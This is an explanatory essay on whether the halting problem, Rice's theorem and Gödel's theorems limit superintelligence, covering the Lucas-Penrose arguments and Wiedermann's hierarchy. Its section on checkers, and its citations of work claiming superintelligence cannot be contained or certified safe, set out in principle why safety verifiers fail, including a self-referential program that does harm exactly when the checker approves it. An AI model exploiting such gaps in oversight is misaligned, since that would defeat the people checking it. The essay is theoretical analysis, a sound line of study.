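# Do the Halting Problem and Gödel's Theorems Limit or Unleash Superintelligence?

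## What the halting problem, Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorems say

The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program, run on a given input, eventually stops or runs forever. No algorithm solves it in every case. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable, and cannot prove its own consistency. People draw opposite conclusions from these theorems about superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes as a machine "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Some philosophers and mathematicians, as the logician Solomon Feferman noted in the London Review of Books in 2006, take Gödel's theorem to prove that machines cannot model minds, which would leave every machine short of a human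 mathematician and so rule out superintelligence. Others draw warnings from the same body of theory. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that nobody could reliably confine such a machine, and Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm could certify it as safe. Whether any of these conclusions follows depends on exactly what the theorems cover.

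### Machines that run other machines

Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, wanted to define what it means to calculate by rule. The machine he described has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, moves one square left or right, and changes state. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, unlike any computer that anyone will build, so a proof that no Turing machine can do something applies to those computers too.

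The table of rules for such a machine is finite, so Turing could write it as a string of symbols and convert the string into a whole number. Encoded this way, a program can be the input to another program. Turing then designed a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine from its tape and does what that machine would do. An ordinary computer is a universal machine except that its memory is finite. All the impossibility proofs below rely on the fact that programs can operate on the text of programs, including their own.

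The limits of Turing machines apply to other computing devices if the Church–Turing thesis, as it is now called, is true. It holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever a mechanical procedure can compute. Turing argued for this by considering a human clerk working with pencil and paper. The clerk can take in only so many squares at a glance, has only so many distinguishable states of mind, and changes one symbol at a time, so a machine can copy each move. Turing conceded that arguments of this sort are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". The thesis is not a theorem, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal notion, but the evidence for it is good. Gödel, Alonzo Church and Turing each proposed a different definition of computability, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, all of the definitions turned out to be equivalent.

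A stronger, physical version of the Church–Turing thesis matters more for superintelligence. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Matthew Fox (2024) states it as the claim that no physical system can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. This includes quantum computers, which an ordinary computer can simulate, though the simulation sometimes takes exponentially longer. If the physical version holds, a superintelligence and a laptop face the same limit on what they can compute, though the superintelligence may be enormously better at everything within that limit.

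### The proof about halting

A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is decidable if a single algorithm always stops with the right answer, and undecidable if no algorithm does. Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but if it never halts, running it will never show that. The University of Scranton's *Notes on Webber's Chapter 18* distinguish a recognition method, which may run forever when the right answer is no, from a decision method, which always returns an answer. The halting problem has a recognition method but no decision method.

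*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives this form of the usual proof, which takes a few lines. Suppose a procedure H decides, for every program and input, whether the program halts. We can then write a program q that takes the text of any program p and runs H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H returns yes, q loops forever, and if H returns no, q halts. When q is given its own text, it therefore halts exactly when it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

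The argument requires that q can contain H and run it, but it doesn't depend on how H works. The same contradiction follows whether H is a page of code or a superintelligent program with a million years of experience reading software.

Hamkins and Nenu find that textbooks are only partly right to credit all this to Turing. His 1936 paper contains neither the phrase "halting problem" nor the argument just given, and he designed his machines to run forever. He proved that it is undecidable whether a machine prints infinitely many digits and, as a consequence, whether it ever prints a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis supplied the name "halting problem" in 1958. A solution to either the printing problem or the halting problem would yield a solution to the other, so Hamkins and Nenu accept giving Turing qualified credit. His version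 is arguably more natural for questions of safety, because it concerns whether a machine will ever perform a certain act.

### From halting to behaviour in general

Reducing problem A to problem B means showing that a solution to B would also give a solution to A. If A is undecidable, B must be undecidable too. A property of programs is behavioural if it depends only on what a program computes, so two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, H. G. Rice (1953) used reduction to prove Rice's theorem, which is that every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable over all programs.

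The modern proof of Rice's theorem is shorter than Rice's own. It starts with a behavioural property, such as printing the word "attack" on at least one input. A program that loops forever on every input and never prints anything lacks this property. (If the looping program has the property being studied, the argument uses the opposite property, since deciding one also decides the other.) The proof also needs a program g that has the property. To find out whether a program M halts on input x, we write a program B that, whatever its own input, first runs M on x silently, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like g.

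- If M halts on x, B gets past its first stage and computes just what g computes, so B has the property.
- If M never halts on x, B never gets past its first stage and computes what the looping program computes, namely nothing, so B lacks the property.

If a method could decide the property, we could therefore apply it to the text of B to determine whether M halts on x. No method can determine this for every M and x, so no method can decide the property.

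Rice showed that, in his setting, the theorem still holds when only programs that always finish are allowed. He took a program's behaviour to be the whole set of numbers it produces as its input runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on. The theorem holds even for the primitive recursive functions, roughly those that a program can compute when each of its loops has a limit fixed before the loop starts. Any single run of a program that always finishes can be checked by carrying it out, but infinitely many other runs remain.

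### All programs and one program

Rice wrote that there is no general method, but he added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Many arguments about AI omit this qualification. The halting proof establishes that for every method there is a program on which the method fails (∀ method ∃ program). It is easy to confuse this with the false claim that there is a program on which every method fails (∃ program ∀ method).

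Consider this program:

```
first = "Good "
second = "morning."
sentence = first + second
print(sentence)
stop
```

Each line runs once, so the program prints its sentence and stops. No theorem prevents us from knowing this. The same reasoning shows that infinitely many other programs halt, since it applies to any program built from simple steps like these, with no loops and no calls to itself. This doesn't make the halting problem decidable, because the reasoning doesn't apply to programs outside that family.

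No single yes-or-no case can be undecidable. Suppose one algorithm ignores its input and prints "yes", and another ignores its input and prints "no". For any yes-or-no question about one program on one input, one of the two gives the right answer. This is no help in practice, because one would still have to know which of them to trust. Hamkins and Nenu mention a program that prints another digit each time it finds a new pair of twin primes, which are primes that differ by two. When they wrote, nobody knew whether it would go on printing forever, but one of the two algorithms already gave the right answer. The example is useful mainly because it shows where the theorem stops applying. "Is this system safe?", asked about one finished system with a fixed definition of safety, cannot be undecidable, though it may be hopelessly hard to answer for other reasons.

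Alfonseca and colleagues likewise caution in their glossary that many programs are predictable, and that the halting result shows only that not all of them are.

### Checkers that are sound and checkers that are complete

People who want assurance about software use a checker, a procedure that reads a program and approves or rejects it against a specification, which states precisely what the program must or must not do. A sound checker never approves an unsafe program, though it may reject safe ones. A complete checker approves every safe program. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. A more sensible sound checker might approve only loop-free programs whose text contains none of the commands that could do what the specification forbids. This checker always gives an answer, but it rejects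 many safe programs.

Over all programs, a checker that always answers cannot be both sound and complete, as long as safety is a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. This follows immediately from Rice's theorem, since such a checker would decide the property. A direct argument also produces a program that the checker gets wrong. Let C be any sound checker that always answers. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own text, so there is a program d that runs C on d's text, does the forbidden thing if C approves, and stops harmlessly if C rejects. If C approved d, d would do harm and C would not be sound. So C rejects d, and d stops harmlessly, which means that C has rejected a safe program and is not complete.

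The program d is an artificial example, written to contradict C. Any argument from d to a conclusion about an actual AI system needs a further premise linking that system to programs like d, and this premise is usually the one that deserves scrutiny.

Allowing a checker to sometimes give no answer helps less than one might expect. Suppose a program counts as unsafe if there is some input on which it eventually does the forbidden thing. A checker that tests the program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, will eventually catch every unsafe program. On a safe program it searches forever, so someone who needs approval before running the program never gets it. No checker can eventually approve every safe program and never approve an unsafe one. If such a checker existed, running it alongside the first would always produce an answer, and the two together would decide an undecidable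 property.

Practical verification tools therefore give up either completeness or generality. Wikipedia's *Rice's theorem* article mentions abstract interpretation, a family of techniques that find many errors but not all, and model checking, which handles only programs with finitely many states. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no verifier of a highly expressive AI can be infallible, complete and computationally tractable at once.

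### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel's theorems are about what formal systems can prove. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof for which a mechanical procedure can tell whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. A machine can therefore check whether a proof is valid and list all the system's theorems one after another. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves the statement or its negation.

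Gödel (1931), in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*, worked with one system, adapted from Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. The general form of the first incompleteness theorem, which includes a 1936 improvement by J. Barkley Rosser, is that any consistent formal system with mechanically recognisable axioms and a certain amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some statement in its own language. Seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication are enough arithmetic. The second incompleteness theorem is that such a system, given slightly more arithmetic, cannot prove the statement that expresses its own consistency.

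Each of the conditions is necessary. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it is complete but useless. Taking all the true statements of arithmetic as axioms gives a consistent and complete system, but no procedure can decide which statements are axioms. The conclusion can also fail for systems with less arithmetic, which cover substantial parts of mathematics. R. B. Braithwaite notes in his introduction to the English translation of Gödel's paper that Mojżesz Presburger found a procedure in 1930 that settles every statement of an arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Alfred Tarski later showed that the elementary theory of the real numbers, which has both operations, is also complete and decidable, as is elementary Euclidean geometry.

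The halting problem gives a short proof of a version of the first theorem. Suppose that F settles every statement of the form "program M halts on input x", and that it never proves such a statement when it is false. F has enough arithmetic to prove that a program halts whenever it does, so if F is consistent, it also never proves that a halting program runs forever. We could then decide whether M halts on x by listing the theorems of F until either the statement or its negation appeared, since one of them must appear and it would be true. But no program can decide the halting problem, so F must leave some statement of this kind unsettled. Such statements tend to be complicated, and Wolfram Science describes them as not at all typical of what comes up in ordinary mathematics.

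Gödel's own, more explicit construction assigns a number to every formula and every proof, so that F can express the relation between a proof and the formula it proves as a relation between numbers. He then built a sentence G that F proves to be equivalent to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also verify that this proof exists, so it would prove the negation of G and be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G. To show that F does not refute G either, Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, which Rosser removed by using a different sentence. The second theorem comes from carrying out this reasoning inside F, which can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If a consistent F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which the first argument rules out.

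### Common misreadings

Much of *Gödel's Theorem*, by the logician Torkel Franzén (2005), is about misuses of these results. Examples discussed in a review by the philosopher Richard Zach include the claim, common on the internet, that the Bible must be either inconsistent or incomplete, and remarks by Freeman Dyson and Stephen Hawking that physics can never have a complete theory. The first claim fails because the Bible is not a formal system of arithmetic. Franzén replied to Dyson and Hawking that Gödel's incompleteness affects the arithmetical part of a physical theory and leaves open whether the theory describes the physical world completely. Zach thought this reply a little too quick, since it is fair to ask what a "complete" physical theory would be.

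A statement is unprovable only relative to a particular system. Probably the most widespread misreading of Gödel's theorem, which Feferman lists among the misconceptions about it, is that he found truths nobody can ever prove. Adding F's unprovable statement to F as a new axiom gives a larger system that proves it in one line, although the larger system has an unprovable statement of its own. Similarly, the second theorem stops F from proving its own consistency, but it does not stop anyone from giving a convincing proof by other means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that the popular version is partly right. Some truths of arithmetic cannot be proved even from the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for all ordinary mathematics, and a proof of them would have to use principles that mathematicians do not now regard as beyond question.

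Alfonseca and colleagues misstate Rice's theorem by applying it to "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, leaving out the condition that the property be behavioural. Without that condition the statement is false. For example, having at most 100 states is a non-trivial property, but it can be decided by counting the states. Some questions about how a program runs are also decidable. One example, from Harvey Mudd College course slides, is whether a machine ever uses more than 500 cells of tape on a given input. The machine has only finitely many configurations within 500 cells, so an algorithm can run it until it halts, exceeds the limit, or repeats a configuration, which means it will loop forever. Questions about a program's text or use of resources each need their own proof, and some are undecidable, such as whether a program ever reaches a given line. Fox makes a related objection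 to Alfonseca and colleagues, that being intelligent, moral or contained is a trait of a machine and Rice's theorem does not automatically extend to such traits.

Although the halting problem is undecidable, people can still prove that particular programs halt or run forever. The outcome isn't random either, because each step of a Turing machine determines the next, and the machine either halts or does not. Imagine a program that searches for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n greater than 2, and stops when it finds some. Mathematicians have known that it will never stop since Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, but they could not have learned this by watching the program run, however long they watched. The word "undecidable" causes some confusion because logicians also use it for a single sentence that a particular system neither proves nor refutes. The halting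 problem is undecidable in the sense that no algorithm can correctly answer the whole infinite class of questions about whether programs halt.

People also apply Gödel's theorems to things that are not formal systems, such as the output of a language model. A language model generates text from patterns it has learned, without axioms or rules of proof that connect its assertions. It may affirm a statement in one conversation and deny it in another, so its output does not meet the theorems' condition of consistency. The software that runs the model belongs to the class of all programs, which Turing's and Rice's theorems are about, but this does not imply that there is a Gödel sentence the model cannot write down or give good reasons for. Lean, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, does implement a formal system, and course notes from the University of Nottingham explain how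 Gödel's argument carries over to it. When a model writes a proof in Lean, Lean's axioms limit what it can prove there, but the same model can also write proofs in a system with stronger axioms.

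## The argument that Gödel's theorem keeps machines below human minds

If Gödel's first theorem limits every program that proves theorems, and does not limit people, then no machine can equal a human mind. Writers have defended versions of this argument since the 1940s. It has four steps:

1. The arithmetic that a machine can prove consists of the theorems of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent and has enough arithmetic, there is a true sentence G, its Gödel sentence, that S does not prove.
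3. A human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The human can therefore do something that the machine cannot. Since S could be any such system, no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

Most mathematical logicians reject the argument, according to *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020), and most of their objections are to step 3.

### Turing's mathematical objection

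Turing (1950) raised an early form of the argument, which he called the mathematical objection, while defending the idea that machines could think. In his imitation game, an interrogator questions a hidden machine and a hidden person to work out which is which. Turing pointed out that for any given machine, there are some yes-or-no questions that it will either answer wrongly or never answer. Such a question describes a second machine, suitably related to the first, and asks whether it will ever answer "Yes" to anything.

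Turing's short reply was that people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He did not think this settled the matter. Someone who catches a machine in a wrong answer really does know something that the machine got wrong, and the feeling of superiority is genuine. But people often give wrong answers themselves, and they have outdone only one machine, when another may answer the same question correctly.

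The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini attributes a further reply to Turing in an abstract reproduced in Chalmers and Bourget's annotated bibliography, *Godelian arguments*. Turing accepted that no finite set of rules yields all mathematical truths, but he thought mathematicians get further by inventing new rules. He expected that a computer could learn to do this too.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas wrote *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) in the wake of Turing's paper. He recalled in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect* (2003) that he had wanted to show that minds are not Turing machines. The 1961 paper opens by saying that Gödel's theorem seems to him to prove mechanism false. Lucas argued that a machine is essentially a concrete instance of a formal system. A consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic therefore has a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce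 as true, though we, "standing outside the system", can see that it is true.

An obvious response is to add the missing sentence to the machine. Lucas replied that this makes a different machine, with a different Gödel sentence. He was offering a method for refuting any claim that the mind is a particular machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* quotes him as saying only that the mind is better than machines in one respect "and therefore different", not that it is better in every respect.

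A machine could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and still be unable to prove one sentence about its own workings. So even if Lucas's argument were sound, it would rule out only a machine that matches everything a human mind can do, not superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

In the argument's first and least controversial step, Lucas reasoned that one could write down a run of a machine as a formal proof, because the machine has a fixed stock of operations and starting assumptions. Krajewski accepts this for anything equivalent to a Turing machine, and adds that neural networks and machine learning do not enlarge the class of computable functions. We could extend this to a language model, whose output is not a set of theorems, by choosing some signal that marks an arithmetical statement as established (Krajewski imagines a green light) and listing every statement the model would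 ever mark. These statements and their logical consequences are the theorems of some formal system. Gödel's theorem requires that system to be consistent, but nothing guarantees that it is.

### How anyone could know that the sentence is true

S can itself prove the statement "if S is consistent, then G is true", and the proof of Gödel's second theorem uses this fact. To go further than S and conclude that G is true, the human has to know that S is consistent.

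This is easy enough to believe for some systems, but there is little reason to expect it for a system as complicated as a program that matches a human mathematician. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. Krajewski illustrates it with W. V. Quine's set theory New Foundations, whose consistency Krajewski still considered an open question in 2020. Anyone could follow Gödel's proof for New Foundations from outside the system without learning whether its Gödel sentence was true.

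Paul Benacerraf, another philosopher, argued in 1967 that we might be machines without being able to find out which ones. We would need a machine's program to write down its Gödel sentence, and the program of a human mind may be too complex for us to comprehend. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him work out the sentence. They might, but that doesn't answer Putnam's objection, because a person can have the complete text of a program and still not know whether it is consistent.

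Lucas's main defence was that his argument is a kind of contest. A mechanist, someone who holds that the mind is a machine, proposes a particular machine as a model of the mind. The mechanist has to vouch for the machine's consistency, since nobody would seriously propose an inconsistent one. Lucas then asks whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, the machine is inconsistent and is eliminated. If it cannot, the machine is consistent, so the sentence is true and Lucas wins the contest.

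Krajewski has two objections. First, the mechanist may not know whether the machine is consistent. No algorithm can sort consistent machines from inconsistent ones, so anyone who demands that the mechanist always get this right is assuming that humans have non-mechanical powers. Second, a machine could do what Lucas does, because constructing a Gödel sentence from a program is a routine calculation, as Gödel knew and as Benacerraf and the statistician I. J. Good pointed out in the 1960s.

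Krajewski turns the second objection into a theorem, building on earlier work by Hao Wang, Judson Webb and G. Lee Bowie. Suppose all Turing machines are numbered, and Lucas has a mechanical method that takes the number of any consistent machine and returns an arithmetical statement that this machine does not prove. The method may also return answers for some inconsistent machines, since no mechanical method can reliably tell consistent machines from inconsistent ones. The theorem is that the method's answers, taken together, are inconsistent.

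For the proof, suppose that the answers are consistent. Because the method is mechanical, some machine, number *k*, proves exactly the statements that the method ever returns. Machine *k* is therefore consistent, so the method must return a statement that *k* does not prove. But *k* proves every statement the method returns. This is a contradiction, so the answers are inconsistent.

The theorem does not require the method's answers to be Gödel sentences, or even true, so refining the method does not help Lucas. He could say that he follows no fixed method, but then he has assumed from the start that his mind is not mechanical. The theorem shows that nobody can refute mechanism by a fixed method of this kind and remain consistent, though it does not show that the mind is a machine.

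C. H. Whiteley gave a simpler illustration in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, but other people can see that it is true and assert it consistently. The parallel is loose because Whiteley's sentence is not a statement of arithmetic, but few people would conclude from it that everyone else has a better mind than Lucas.

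### Human error and machine error

So far the critics have granted that human reasoning is consistent and denied only that we can know this, but it may in fact be inconsistent. A machine equivalent to a human would then be inconsistent too, and Gödel's theorem would not limit what it could prove.

Lucas thought this unlikely. He granted that people contradict themselves, but said they withdraw one of the claims when someone points it out, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every statement. His reply is persuasive about everyday slips but weaker against a contradiction that nobody has noticed, which could sit in our principles like a bug in a large program, doing no harm in ordinary use. Gottlob Frege was as careful as anyone, yet his system of logic was inconsistent. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.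 Krajewski finds it very implausible that human thought is hopelessly inconsistent, but does not think anyone can rule it out.

Human and machine errors should be judged by the same standard. If correctable mistakes do not count against a mathematician's underlying competence, they should not count against a machine's. Putnam observed that simulating mathematicians who change their minds about what they have proved would require a program that can also revise its conclusions. Such programs exist, he wrote, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to them. Turing had made much the same point in 1947, when he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

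### Penrose's two arguments

The physicist and mathematician Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and revised it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His first version resembles Lucas's but uses Turing's theorem about halting. By 1994 he had narrowed its conclusion to the claim that human mathematicians do not establish truths by using an algorithm they can know to be sound. Here, a sound algorithm is one that yields only true statements.

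Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this conclusion but does not think it threatens artificial intelligence. Our reasoning might follow a sound algorithm that we cannot know to be sound. Penrose tried to rule out this possibility by arguing that any such algorithm would consist of axioms and rules of inference, and that we could check each of them, since we would be unlikely to rely on rules we found dubious. Chalmers replies that the algorithm could be a simulation of an entire brain. Some set of axioms and rules is mathematically guaranteed to give the same results, but a single "rule" might be as complicated as the brain itself.

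Penrose's second argument does not need this check. Suppose that a formal system F captures everything that a certain mathematician can prove. The mathematician reasons as follows:

- If I am F, then F is sound, because my reasoning is sound.
- The larger system F′, which is F plus the assumption "I am F", is then sound too, so its Gödel sentence is true and F′ cannot prove it.
- But I have just derived that sentence from the assumption that I am F. F′ has this assumption and all my powers of reasoning, so F′ can prove the sentence after all.
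- This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers found no obvious flaw in this argument and thought it deserved much more attention than its predecessors. He thought the problem was the mathematician's certainty of being sound. Consider any reasoner, mechanical or not, that knows basic arithmetic, can tell what it believes and draws simple inferences. We can use arithmetic to construct a sentence K that is equivalent to "I do not believe K". The reasoner can work out that if it believed K, it would believe both that it believes K and that it does not, so if it is consistent, it does not believe K. If it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it does not believe K. That conclusion is equivalent to K, so it now believes K and has contradicted itself.

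This reasoning does not involve computation, so an entirely non-mechanical mind would fall into the same contradiction if it were certain of its own consistency. Penrose's contradiction therefore gives no particular reason to deny that the mathematician is a machine.

Penrose (1996) answered that Chalmers's contradiction arises only for a reasoner whose beliefs may be about anything. He restricted his own argument to statements that a particular computation never halts. He imagined a non-computational oracle that asserts every true statement of this kind and nothing else. The oracle could privately trust itself without contradiction, because the troublesome sentence K is not of this kind, so the oracle never has to assert it.

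This answers Chalmers's objection as stated. Krajewski argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow, because the restricted argument needs a mathematician who knows that F is sound. If F is in fact the mathematician's own reasoning but she doesn't know that it is, she can trust her reasoning without knowing that F is sound. The philosopher Peter Koellner later formalized these arguments in a theory of arithmetic and knowledge, and Krajewski reports that strict counterparts of Lucas's argument and of both of Penrose's fail in that theory.

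Penrose also had an argument from plausibility, which critics tend to pass over. He conceded that an unknowable or unsound algorithm is logically possible, but asked whether anyone would believe in it without a prior commitment to computationalism. Mathematicians can go beyond the standard axioms of set theory by accepting, for example, that those axioms are consistent. Natural selection can hardly have favoured an algorithm for this among our remote ancestors. Penrose found it easier to suppose that it favoured a general capacity to understand, and that this capacity is not computational. He seems right that selection favoured a general capacity, but a general capacity that arose for other reasons could also be computational. This argument is about what is likely, and it no longer depends much on Gödel's theorem.

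The argument still has defenders. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, an October 2025 essay on the website Against Professional Philosophy, presents it as part of a case against artificial general intelligence. The essay states that the argument requires an ideal mathematician who never endorses a false statement of the relevant kind, or who is at least entitled to trust the soundness of each system under discussion. It also acknowledges that a mechanist can escape the conclusion by rejecting these assumptions.

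### Gödel's either-or

Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but he did not think his theorem proved it. In his 1951 Gibbs Lecture, he drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could solve, or both.

Gödel distinguished objective mathematics, which consists of all true mathematical propositions, from subjective mathematics, which consists of everything humans could prove by any means. No machine can generate all of objective mathematics without error. Suppose that some machine generates exactly subjective mathematics, and that human reasoning is consistent. The machine's Gödel sentence is then true, but neither the machine nor any human can prove it. The sentence is equivalent to the claim that a certain equation with whole-number coefficients has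 no whole-number solutions, so it would be a definite problem about ordinary numbers that humans could never solve. If humans could solve every problem of this kind, no machine could generate exactly subjective mathematics. Gödel was convinced that humans could, but on other grounds.

He told the logician Hao Wang in 1972 that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it empirically. They could not prove that it was equivalent, or that it produced only correct theorems. The philosopher Haim Gaifman drew a similar moral in 2000, in an abstract that Chalmers and Bourget reproduce: if a computer does simulate all our mathematical reasoning, we cannot fully grasp how it works. So Gödel's position allows people to build a machine that equals human mathematicians. What it denies them is a proof that the machine is reliable. (Panigrahy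 and Sharan have since proved a related theorem about AI systems that people trust to be accurate.)

The weak point of Gödel's version is its assumption that human reasoning is consistent. The computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth later proved a version without that assumption. His theorem concerns any agent, human or otherwise, asked to choose between "this program halts" and "this program does not halt". Either no software can reproduce the agent's answers, or the agent does not choose the true answer for a specific program. If software did reproduce the answers and they were always true, that software would solve the halting problem.

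Charlesworth's theorem is secure because it assumes so little, but it also shows less about human beings than Gödel hoped to show. An agent that is mistaken about a single program satisfies the second alternative. Most people would accept that human mathematicians make such mistakes, and if they do, the theorem gives no reason to think that software could not match them.

### The mathematics of 2026

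Lucas and Penrose had an idealised mathematician in mind. Many readers have drawn a more practical lesson from Gödel's theorem, that machines can only follow rules and lack the insight real mathematics requires. The logician Paul Rosenbloom wrote in 1950 that the theorem shows machines cannot solve some problems, and that "brains are indispensable".

By the end of 2026 the practical lesson was plainly wrong. In May, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard (roughly, intractable in the worst case). In his blog post "The Mathocalypse", the computer scientist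 Scott Aaronson quoted Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, made with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the model through the proof until, as he put it, "Claude began to leave me in awe" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

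One could credit the insight in the Riemann proof to Alpöge, at least in part, but it is much harder to say this of the other two results. Those two results also count against Penrose's view that deliberate AI construction was unlikely to produce a machine with real mathematical ability. The ability to invent constructions in complexity theory came from training, without anyone writing an algorithm for it, and the designers cannot read it off the finished system as a list of axioms and rules. Chalmers had raised roughly this possibility against Penrose.

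None of this refutes the claim about an idealised mind. The Unique Games proof has a version in Lean, so one formal system can prove it, and that system still has a Gödel sentence. A defender of Lucas can always say that an ideal mind, with unlimited time and no errors, would see the truth of some sentence that a given machine misses. No number of theorems proved by machines or humans could settle whether this is true. The claim depends on whether the ideal mind can know that the machine is consistent, and nobody has shown that it can.

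But a superintelligence doesn't have to match an ideal mind. Bostrom defines it by comparison with the best human brains, which make mistakes, run out of time, and could not check a program as complex as themselves thoroughly enough to certify that it is consistent.

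## The argument that limits on all computers rule out superintelligence

Another argument against superintelligence does not assume, as Lucas and Penrose did, that human minds have powers no machine has. Its premises are that every AI is a computer program and that no program can solve an undecidable problem such as the halting problem. According to this argument, the intelligence of computers must therefore stop growing at some point, however fast they become, and that point is close to human intelligence. The premises are true given the physical Church–Turing thesis. But the theorems are not about human beings, so they cannot by themselves show that the limit is close to human intelligence.

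### Wiedermann's hierarchy of minds

Jiří Wiedermann, a computer scientist, tried to supply the missing step in 2012. He accepts that thinking is a kind of computation, but he considers the classical Turing machine a poor model of a thinker. The machine receives all its input at the start, computes, stops, and begins its next task with a blank tape, whereas people and societies continually take in information, change their own make-up, and have no fixed stopping point. Wiedermann also counts instruments as part of the thinker, so astronomers and the Hubble telescope form one "cognitive system".

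Such a system is finite at any given moment. Wiedermann cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a kilogram of matter in a litre of space can store at most about 10³¹ bits, which allows an enormous but finite number of configurations. He therefore models a cognitive system over time as an endless sequence of finite machines, each of which keeps some of the states of the machine before it. No algorithm has to generate the sequence. Evolutionary pressure or a chance conversation might determine the next machine.

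Wiedermann and Jan van Leeuwen had already shown that these sequences are equivalent to Turing machines with advice. Advice is a string the machine receives from outside as it works. It may depend on the length of the input so far but not on its content, and it need not be computable. With the right advice, a machine can solve the halting problem. For each size of program and input, the advice gives the program that runs longest before halting. The machine runs that program until it halts and counts the steps. Any program of the same size still running after that many steps will never halt.

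Wiedermann concludes that cognitive systems can in principle do more than Turing machines. The more advice a system receives, the more problems it can solve, so there are infinite hierarchies of ever more capable systems. Some levels correspond roughly to human intelligence, and infinitely many lie above it.

He then argues that human-level intelligence lies within the class Σ₂, part of what logicians call the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by how many alternations of "there is" and "for every" it takes to state them. In the definition that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use, a set A of whole numbers is in Σ₂ if there is a relation S that a program can check, such that

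k ∈ A ⇔ ∃a ∀b S(k, a, b).

The halting problem needs only the first quantifier, so it belongs to Σ₁. A program halts if *there is* a number of steps after which it has stopped. The question of whether a program halts on only finitely many inputs needs both quantifiers. This is true if *there is* a number a such that, *for every* b, the program does not halt within b steps on any input between a and b. Even a machine that could look up the answer to any halting question could not decide every Σ₂ problem. It could confirm each "yes", but it might search forever when the answer was "no".

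Wiedermann bases his case for Σ₂ partly on Penrose's suggestion that human minds might be able to decide questions of this form. He also appeals to models of a mind that keeps changing its answer. One model is a Turing machine that never stops and whose states are each coloured red or green. Its answer is "yes" if from some point on it stays green. Such machines recognise exactly the Σ₂ sets. To apply one to the halting problem, we colour the halting state green and everything else red, then run the program. The machine turns green for good if the program halts and stays red forever if it doesn't, but while it is red, someone watching can't tell whether it will ever turn green.

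Finally, Wiedermann infers that artificial systems may reach the human level but not the levels above it. He knows of no way to obtain useful advice on purpose, apart from speculative schemes for computing near black holes. Exponentially faster hardware would not help either, because some of the quantities involved grow faster than any computable function.

Wiedermann presents the placement in Σ₂ as a thesis, and it is only an upper bound. Every decidable problem also belongs to Σ₂, so the bound covers a pocket calculator as well as any AI that obeys the physical Church–Turing thesis, however capable. Systems within the bound can differ enormously in ability, and the bound does not show that people are near the top of that range.

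A system that has existed for a finite time has received only a finite amount of advice, and a programmer could write any finite list into an ordinary program. Only the whole infinite sequence of advice could let a system compute more than a Turing machine can, and no system ever receives all of it.

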